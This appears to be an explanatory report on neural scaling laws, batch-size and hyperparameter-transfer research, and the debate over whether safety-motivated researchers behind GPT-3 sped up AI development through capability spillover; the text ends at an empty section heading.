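# Scaling Laws and Hyperparameter Transfer: How Research on Model Behaviour Became Training Practice, and What It Suggests About Interpretability

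## Background: loss, scale and research that serves two purposes

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Hyperparameter transfer means tuning the settings of a training run on a small network and then using them on a much larger one. Both began as attempts to understand how networks behave, and both now help developers plan the training of large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Some of the people who worked on scaling laws did so partly because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Their work is therefore relevant to a problem in AI safety, which is that research that explains AI systems can also make them more powerful, whether or not anyone wants that.

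### How a language model learns

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

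Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and researchers quote the average loss over many tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

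Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the model and works out the gradient, which records, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In the plainest optimizer the rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

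and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Steps that are too small waste computation. Steps that are too large overshoot, and the loss can climb until the run collapses. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used Adam, an optimizer that also rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and they ran it for 250,000 steps with about half a million tokens in each batch. The learning rate, the batch size, the width and the choice of optimizer are all hyperparameters, meaning that someone has to choose them before training begins.

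Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. With N parameters and D tokens, that gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it then knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

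All this describes pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most compute. Developers then adapt the resulting base model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. The scaling laws in this history mostly concern pre-training, and how much they have contributed to recent progress is open to argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. But larger pre-training runs still help, as Raschka (2026) concluded in November in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using OpenAI's own measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict the next token.

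### What a power law buys

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power. Take a made-up model family whose loss is 2.5 at some starting level of compute. Suppose that 1.5 of this is a floor that no amount of training can remove. There must be some floor, since text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader; Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify it with the entropy of natural text. Suppose also that the remaining 1.0 falls as compute to the power −0.05:

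loss = 1.5 + 1.0 × (compute ÷ starting compute)^−0.05

Using ten times the compute multiplies the removable loss (the part above the floor) by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which reduces it by about 11%.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 2.391 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 2.294 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 2.208 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 2.001 |

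Halving the loss above the floor takes 2²⁰ (slightly more than a million) times as much compute. Plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, this loss forms a straight line with a slope of −0.05, so researchers can measure the line at small scale and extend it to larger scales.

The exponent in the example is close to the one that Kaplan and colleagues published for compute, although their formula has no floor and applies to the whole loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) inverts their law to show that, if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. These returns are very poor by the ordinary standards of computer science, but they were predictable. The essay argues that AI companies were impressed anyway because budgets had a lot of room to grow, and even a model costing thousands of times more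 than any earlier experiment might be worth the money.

Because the exponent is small, it takes a large increase in compute to lower the loss slightly, so a small drop in loss from any other source is equivalent to a large increase in compute. In the made-up family, a better training method that lowers the loss above the floor by 1% has the same effect as 22% more compute. A badly chosen setting that leaves the loss above the floor 5% too high wastes more than 60% of the compute, because a run with the right setting would have done equally well with less than 40% of it. Researchers call the factor in such comparisons a compute-equivalent gain.

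Real curves are less regular. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published four points from its own training recipe in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), at roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models with different vocabularies. On private code that the models had not seen, the loss was 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The first two tenfold increases in operations each cut the total loss by 9 or 10%, about twice the cut in the made-up family, and the last cut it by 4%. If the loss followed a single power law above a floor, each drop would be the same fraction of the one before. The drops of 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008 don't fit that pattern, and four rounded points from one company are too few to tell why.

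A smooth loss curve also doesn't guarantee smooth progress in what a model can do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80% of the time. A scaling law forecasts the average loss over all the text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on the task can jump while the average barely changes.

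### Why a run that happens once needs a forecast

Developers would have little need for scaling laws or hyperparameter transfer if they could train their largest model twenty times with different settings and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train such models only once, so they want good estimates of the settings in advance. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

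Developers train a model at full size only once, but they train many smaller models first, and these experiments cost more in total than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that people in the industry often call the preparatory experiments "derisking runs".

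These experiments are useful only if small-scale results carry over to large scale, and a scaling law describes how they do. In the made-up family, a developer could train models at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, fit the curve, and predict a loss of 2.208 at 1,000 units before ordering the chips. Scaling laws can also help a developer divide a compute budget. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against data. *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compares a 20-billion-parameter model that sees 40% of the available data with a 200-billion-parameter model that sees 4%. The two runs use the same compute but can end with quite different losses. Ganguli and colleagues say scaling laws have shifted the industry from "artisanal trial-and-error" towards predictable engineering, and argue that they "de-risk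 investments" in large models.

Such a forecast assumes that the large model trains as well as the small ones did, but hyperparameters that work for small models may not work for a large one. For *Tensor Programs V* (2022), researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 units, using the default rules for setting initial weights and learning rates. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over that range. The widest network performed very badly or failed to train at all with the learning rate that was best for the narrowest.

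Microsoft's *µTransfer*, an article on the same work, explains the cause. A unit in a wide layer adds up signals from many units in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the sum of n contributions grows only as the square root of n. The updates to those weights all come from the same data, so their contributions are correlated and their sum grows in proportion to n. Going from 256 to 8,192 units multiplies n by 32 and its square root by less than 6. The default rules shrink the initial weights enough to offset the square-root growth, but they don't correct for the faster growth from the updates. The network's internal signals therefore start at a reasonable size at any width, but they grow after a single step of training, and they grow more in wider networks.

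One way to deal with this is to use theory to change the rules so that the best settings stay the same as the width grows. Another is to find the best settings by experiment. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly one million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and fitted formulas to the best settings it found. In its data, the optimal learning rate follows a power law in both model size and amount of data, while the optimal batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. Few groups have enough compute to repeat these experiments every time they change their recipe, which is a large part of the theory's appeal.

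### Capability spillover

Better forecasts and better hyperparameter settings let developers reach a lower loss on a given budget. When the research behind them aimed at understanding or safety, this is an example of capability spillover, in which such research also makes AI systems more capable.

The closest thing to a standard definition comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Research meant to improve a measure of safety can produce a model that scores better on that measure without being more capable otherwise, or one that scores better because it is more capable in general. They call this general gain in capability a "capabilities externality". Work on truthfulness is one of their examples, since a model can become more truthful by knowing more. They ask researchers to report both the gain in safety and the gain on a proxy for general ability, such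 as accuracy on a standard image test. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, uses the phrase "differential safety progress" for improvement in safety relative to capability, and reports that it is hard to know in advance which benchmarks are independent of general ability.

Comparing safety gains with capability gains doesn't quite work for scaling laws, because a formula for predicting loss has no safety score. Any safety benefit would have to come indirectly, through better forecasts or better understanding. Capability spillover isn't automatically harmful, either. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the effect of greater capability on safety as mixed, because a more capable model can avoid some failures but also do more damage. Arguments about particular pieces of research tend to go wrong before that comparison begins, by treating three separate questions as one.

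In this report, the evidence for a study's purpose is what the researchers wrote and said at the time, along with who employed and funded them. A study can have more than one purpose. Microsoft's article presents its work on wide networks as fundamental theory and, in the same opening paragraphs, as a way to avoid costly trial and error.

Later papers, training recipes and developers' own accounts show how people used a research finding. In 2022, for instance, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the field had been training ever larger models because of the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had found. This is good evidence of how the law was used, but it has no bearing on why anyone looked for it.

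Most of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. The answer depends on how many other groups were close to the same result and how soon they would have reached it. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the LessWrong forum, frames the question for interpretability researchers as a comparison between the effort others will spend exploiting a technique and the effort they would have spent if its inventor had never published it. The post warns that this comparison is very hard to make. It also separates small improvements to existing designs from findings that change how the whole field works, such as scaling laws.

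Time is a convenient unit for the comparison. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss is worth about five months of that growth. But if a rival group would have published the same method three months later, the original paper gave its users the saving only three months early, and its lasting effect may be close to nothing. The answers to the three questions therefore need not agree. Developers may adopt a safety-motivated result everywhere and still end up about where they would have been without it, while an obscure paper written for purely commercial reasons may bring a technique forward by years.

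Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer are a useful comparison because they also began as descriptions of how networks behave, and enough years have passed to see how those descriptions came to be used in training. Interpretability research is at an earlier stage, but its findings could be used in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists faster progress in capabilities among the ways this research could do harm.

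## 2017 to 2020: the first scaling laws and GPT-3

By 2017 most people who trained neural networks believed that more data and larger models would give better results, but it was harder to say how much better. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, set out to measure this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They wanted to estimate how much data and compute the next gain in accuracy would require.

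### Error against data and model size

The Baidu group studied German-to-English translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, so that the largest had hundreds of times as much data as the smallest. For every subset, they searched for the model that did best on examples held back from training. The experiments would have taken a single GPU about 50 years.

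Once a subset of the training data was large enough for a network to do better than guessing, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent that depended on the task.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error when data doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, word by word | Loss | −0.066 | 4% |
| Text, character by character | Loss | −0.094 | 6% |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 8% |
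| Speech | Share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 19% |
| Images | Share of images misclassified | −0.309 | 19% |

At the word-level exponent, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and the Baidu group couldn't explain why theirs were smaller in magnitude. Changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the exponents. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network, which read text one step at a time, had word-level exponents within about 1% of each other. Switching to the Adam optimizer lowered the character-level loss by about 5% at every dataset size but left the exponent almost unchanged.

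This regularity was immediately useful. If two designs improve at the same rate, a comparison on a small dataset shows which will do better on a large one. A model that drifts off the line probably has something wrong with it. When their own language models did this on the largest subsets, Hestness and colleagues searched the hyperparameters again, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A 2019 follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, proposed that companies use the curves to work out how much data and how large a model they would need to reach a target accuracy.

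The Baidu method still needed an expensive search for the best model at every data size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, avoided the search by deciding in advance how a network would grow, usually by getting wider, and by keeping all the other hyperparameters fixed. On six image datasets and three text datasets they varied the number of parameters at least 4,000-fold and the amount of data 32- to 64-fold, each independently of the other. With the data fixed, a growing model improved until it reached a plateau that depended on the amount of data. With the model fixed, more data helped until it reached a plateau that depended on the model. The simplest formula that does both is

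error ≈ a ÷ nᵅ + b ÷ mᵝ + c

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that neither can remove. (They added a correction for models too small to do better than guessing.) They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and it then predicted the full-scale errors on a large image set and a 100-million-word text set to within about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula of the same shape for language models in 2022. The weak point is the fixed hyperparameters. They made the method cheap, but the best learning rate shifts as a network widens, so some of the larger networks may have done worse than they could have. The largest text model had only 41 million parameters.

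### Batch size and the gradient noise scale

A larger batch lets more chips work on each update, so a run finishes sooner. Past some point, a larger batch wastes compute, but that point varied enormously between tasks. Researchers had used batches of thousands of images for image recognition and over a million frames for an agent that played the video game Dota 2, and they mostly found these limits by trial and error. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a way to predict them. They did the work at OpenAI and presented it as part of a larger attempt to understand how learning scales with compute and data. They cited the Baidu paper as an earlier answer to the same question and thanked two of its authors for comments on a draft.

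Their argument starts from the fact that the gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress made per update. When the batch is large, the estimate is already almost exact, and doubling it again costs twice as much for almost nothing. The changeover comes roughly where noise and signal are equal, and in its simplest form this gives the gradient noise scale:

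noise scale = variance of the gradient across single examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

The variance here is summed over all the parameters. To get from this ratio to a forecast, they approximated the loss near the current weights by a quadratic curve and worked out the best step for each batch size. The progress per update is then

progress = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

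so a batch equal to the noise scale makes half the greatest possible progress, and one ten times larger makes 91% of it. Averaged over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between the number of updates and the number of examples:

(updates ÷ fewest possible − 1) × (examples ÷ fewest possible − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. A run at that size uses twice the minimum of each. A run at ten times that size uses 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum number of examples. Compared with the run at the critical size, it needs 45% fewer updates but 5.5 times the compute.

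To test this, they trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and compared the critical batch size with the noise scale. For a language model, the critical size was about 100,000 tokens and the noise scale 150,000. For ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the figures were 15,000 and 30,000 images. But the noise scale was ten times smaller than the critical size for one-on-one Dota 2 (300,000 frames against 3 million) and twenty times smaller for a small network that learned to reproduce pictures (2 images against 40). Critical batch sizes varied by a factor of tens of thousands or more between tasks, so an estimate that is usually right to within a factor of ten still removes most of the search. Measuring the noise scale also takes almost no extra computation, because a run spread over many chips already computes the gradient on each chip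 and the average over all of them, and the noise scale can be calculated from the lengths of the two. One run with a modest batch is enough, provided its learning rate is well tuned.

McCandlish and colleagues say their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", and the case for the method is that it worked. They also found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls and, at equal loss, hardly depends on model size. This later let them forecast the right batch size for a model before anyone had trained it.

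### Three power laws for language models

McCandlish and Kaplan led the 2020 study of language models that made the phrase "scaling laws" familiar. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training data was between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it.

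| What limits the loss | Fitted law | Fall in loss if doubled | Fall in loss if multiplied by ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, C, in operations | (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The parameter law applies to models trained almost to convergence on plentiful text, and for 1.5 billion parameters it gives a loss of about 2.3. The data law applies to a large model whose training stops when its loss on unseen text no longer falls. The compute law applies when the model size is the best one for each compute budget and the batches are small enough. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents are the main finding. The data exponent is close to the one the Baidu group had found for text with a different kind of network.

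The shape of a network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 layers of 4,288 units came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of 1,600 units. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of most of its microscopic details. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained their laws.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that the best model size grew more slowly than the data, roughly as data to the power 0.7 for text. Kaplan and colleagues found instead that data could grow more slowly than the model. A model eight times larger needed only about five times as much text to keep overfitting in check.

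### Dividing a larger budget

Developers got the most direct practical guidance from a rule for splitting compute between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned this rule in 2022, but it shaped the largest models for two years. It came from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.077 + (2,100 ÷ S)^0.76

The left-hand term is the loss that a model of this size would reach with unlimited training, and the right-hand term is the extra loss from stopping early. Each update takes more compute with a larger model or a larger batch, so a larger model gets fewer updates from the same total compute. The total loss is lowest when the right-hand term is about a tenth of the left-hand term. The batch size is set to the critical batch size from the noise-scale work, which grows as the loss falls. From these relations, Kaplan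 and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and batch size as compute to the power 0.24, while the number of updates should barely grow, as compute to the power 0.03. The number of tokens is batch size times updates, so it should grow as compute to the power 0.27.

The table gives numerical values for this, calculated from the paper's constants for a run that uses the critical batch size and sees each token once.

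| Compute, in operations | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 1.7 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5 |
| 1.7 × 10²² | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

A developer with a thousand times as much compute would therefore make the model 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times as much text. Nearly all of the extra text would go into larger batches, and the number of updates would rise by less than a quarter.

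This seems to conflict with the table of power laws, in which loss falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to larger models reaching a lower loss from the same number of tokens, and so needing fewer tokens to reach any given target. The exponent of 0.095 also describes a different situation, in which a model goes over a limited dataset repeatedly until it starts to overfit. In the budget problem the text is unlimited, and more of it only reduces the penalty for stopping early, which shrinks quickly anyway.

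Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually trained until the loss was about 2% above its final value. Stopping earlier, at 10%, and using a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

They acknowledged that they had no theory to show where the laws could be trusted. They also said they might have failed to tune a hyperparameter that affects scaling, such as the size of the initial weights, and that they had not tried higher learning rates on the short runs the rule favoured. Larger models had needed lower learning rates, which they set by a rule of thumb, and they suspected that the network's width was involved.

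The laws also contradicted each other at large scale. Because the rule adds tokens so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had used more than a third of that compute in training.

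### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, that they relied on the scaling-law analysis to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters that trained on about 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. For about the same compute, OpenAI trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. All eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, trained on that number of tokens. A shortage of text was not the reason, since the largest source, a filtered collection of web pages, held 410 billion tokens and training used less than half of it.

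According to the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish initially predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and "applied scaling laws to help predict and guide model and data scaling decisions". The team also measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to guide the batch size, which rose from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest.

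The scaling laws don't explain the exact size of GPT-3. For its training budget of 3.1 × 10²³ operations, the formulas behind the table above give about 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. OpenAI built a model a little over half that size and trained it on twice as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a model 0.6 times the ideal size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. So OpenAI probably used the laws to decide on a very large model and a modest amount of text, and chose the exact size for other reasons.

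GPT-3 also tested the scaling laws, since its largest version had more than 100 times as many parameters as any model used to derive them. Brown and colleagues report that the loss continued to follow the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation. GPT-3 scored 76% without seeing any examples of the task on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. This was 8 points above the previous best. Other researchers had recently pointed out that doubling model size had raised LAMBADA scores by only 1.5 points, and had argued that ever more hardware and data were not the way forward.

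Other developers then copied the proportions. Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest models of the next two years and say they were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens because their developers followed Kaplan's paper and GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
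| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

DeepMind even used the same amount of text to train smaller versions of Gopher, with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, according to the training figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Sources disagree on how much text Google used to train LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues give 168 billion tokens, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 674 billion.

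It is less clear how much of this growth the scaling laws caused than how closely developers followed them. Model sizes were already rising fast. Brown and colleagues trace the largest Transformer language models from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, before GPT-3 multiplied the record by ten. Developers who saw GPT-3 succeed also had a reason to build something similar, whether or not they believed the formulas. But Ganguli and colleagues, writing at Anthropic in 2022, say that many institutions had started building large models in response to the predictability of scaling laws, and because such models could earn money. According to Forethought, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, have also said that the discovery of the laws led them to scale up so sharply. The laws' influence is clearest in the ratio of parameters to training text.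 Kaplan's analysis led OpenAI to put most of its growing training budget into parameters, whereas earlier models such as RoBERTa had used far more text for their size.

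## 2018 to 2026: the safety-motivated researchers and the dispute over their effect

Several of the researchers behind OpenAI's scaling laws had worked on AI safety. McCandlish, Kaplan and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 paper on batch size and, with Tom Brown, the 2020 scaling-law paper. Brown went on to be first author of the GPT-3 paper. All four left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with the stated aim of putting safety first. Some people who share their worries about AI think they did as much as anyone to speed up its development. Whether that is right depends mostly on what other companies would have done without them.

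### Who did the work

Amodei and Brown had published on safety before they worked on scaling. In 2017 they wrote a paper with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, on teaching an AI system what people want by having them compare pairs of its behaviours. In an early test, a simulated figure learned to do backflips from people's comparisons. Developers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and use it in post-training. Kaplan came from physics. He was a close friend of Amodei from graduate school and worked at OpenAI part time, according to the journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about the company.

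The safety-motivated researchers were not the only people at OpenAI who wanted larger models. Alec Radford created GPT-1 and led the later GPT work jointly with Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, directed the scaling of Transformers and turned to safety work only years later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, also backed the plan for GPT-3. Crediting or blaming the safety researchers alone leaves out people who had other reasons to build larger models.

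### Reasons given at the time and afterwards

The best evidence from the period of a safety motive for building bigger language models is an interview Amodei gave Hao in 2019. "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on," he told her, and he wanted it to be strong enough for a real conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak for that. Hao writes that Amodei and other safety researchers therefore trained larger and larger models on a dataset that Radford was expanding, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The scaling laws came from another of Amodei's teams, which had earlier measured how fast the field's use of compute was growing. The stated aim of the 2018 paper was to understand how learning scales with compute and data.

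Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI had warned publicly that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a larger model could be worse. Amodei wanted to scale as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that OpenAI would have a lead and could use it to make the model safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 Nvidia chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a run on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable.

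This part of Hao's account is a reconstruction published years after the events. Someone who has worked at Anthropic since 2021 has called her an unreliable source on that company, without giving details. But her account of the GPT-3 decision concerns OpenAI, and it agrees with the GPT-3 paper on the main point, that OpenAI chose a much larger model than was then usual.

The founders later gave their own account in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They wrote that in the mid-2010s some of them noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. In 2019 several of them made the idea precise by developing scaling laws, which helped justify GPT-3. They presented the laws as a reason to worry because, if progress follows compute and compute keeps growing, very capable AI may arrive soon. In his 2019 interview, Amodei had described the opposite order, in which a safety project required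 a larger model. Both accounts may be true, since the RLHF work shows that he cared about safety before the laws existed, and the laws could still have made the problem look more urgent.

Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, gave US senators the same history that December. Much of it repeats the company's text from March almost word for word, so it is hardly independent, though it changes "some of us noticed" to "we discovered". Neither version mentions the Baidu group, whose work McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had cited in 2018, or claims that anyone looked for the scaling laws in order to make AI safer. The documents support a safety motive for building large language models and staying ahead of competitors, but they offer much less support for a safety motive behind the research on scaling laws.

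### The charge that they sped up the race

In September 2025, critics within the AI safety community argued that researchers who wanted time to work on safety had no good reason to publish a recipe for faster progress. The scaling-law paper drew competitors' attention to larger models, and the GPT-3 paper showed what such models could do. By the critics' count, the group increased data 100-fold, parameters 1,000-fold and compute 10,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3, in about three years. The plan to hold back GPT-3 also failed, because OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him about this.

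Hao's reporting supplies most of the evidence that other companies reacted. GPT-3 shocked researchers at Google, where Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to pool its compute and train one giant model. Researchers at Facebook pressed their managers for similar resources but had to make do with what they could gather themselves. DeepMind decided to put more resources into language models because of GPT-3.

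Part of DeepMind's case for language models had come earlier from Geoffrey Irving, a former research lead in OpenAI's safety group. Shortly after he joined DeepMind in October 2019, Hao writes, he circulated a memo that he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for the benefits of scaling language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", the idea that training on language alone could take AI a long way. This was about three months before the scaling-law paper appeared, so withholding the paper would not have kept the idea inside OpenAI when researchers could take it to new jobs. It is hard to tell how much the memo mattered, because Hao attributes the shift in funding to GPT-3.

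The laws also influenced the founding of another competitor. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that, because scaling laws meant the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, "we're on a clock". A group that waited would find it harder to catch up.

Few of the replies dispute that GPT-3 sped up AI development. Some defenders say that it is better for companies that worry about the risks to be at the frontier, and that if safety-minded people refuse to work on capabilities, they mainly leave that work to people who care less. An early investor in Anthropic, responding to criticism about funding, said the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capital, so declining to invest would not have slowed them. The Anthropic employee who criticised Hao rejected the whole case as one-sided and disputed many of its facts, again without listing them.

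### Would others have scaled anyway?

The safety-motivated researchers' effect on the scaling laws is a separate question from their effect on funding. Without them, someone else would probably have fitted similar curves to Transformers within a year or two, since the Baidu group had found power laws for text in 2017 and Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula combining data and parameters in 2019. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was more distinctive, but it lasted only until 2022.

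Knowing the law did not lead Baidu to build a GPT-3. It had about two years' head start on the basic finding, but Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared Baidu, like Alibaba and Huawei, treated large language models as an addition to its other research. In early 2023 a Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without a clear picture of the product. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not commit very large sums until ChatGPT had shown them a market. The scarce resource seems to have been willingness to spend, which a formula could affect only by making the investment look safer.

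Google is the most disputed case. It had invented the Transformer, and Hao writes that its leaders did not adopt Dean's proposal until ChatGPT frightened them into a "code red". But Google was slow mainly in strategy and products. It had trained LaMDA, and in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, it presented PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. These models came after GPT-3, so they can't show what Google would have done without it.

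The trend before GPT-3 gives a rough lower estimate of how much OpenAI sped up scaling. The largest Transformer language models had grown about 170-fold in under two years, to 17 billion parameters in early 2020. At that rate, the tenfold increase to GPT-3 would have taken roughly nine months. GPT-3 came about three months after the 17-billion-parameter model, so it was perhaps half a year ahead of the trend. The critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. They give no calculation, but the trend may understate OpenAI's effect, because it includes OpenAI's own GPT-1 and GPT-2 and because each tenfold step needed a much larger budget than the last.

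Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. According to Hao, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 that April, nine months before the scaling-law paper, persuaded Bill Gates enough for the deal to go through. If the safety researchers' work on GPT-2 made that demonstration possible, it may have mattered more to the race than anything they published about scaling laws.

### Whether a small speed-up grows

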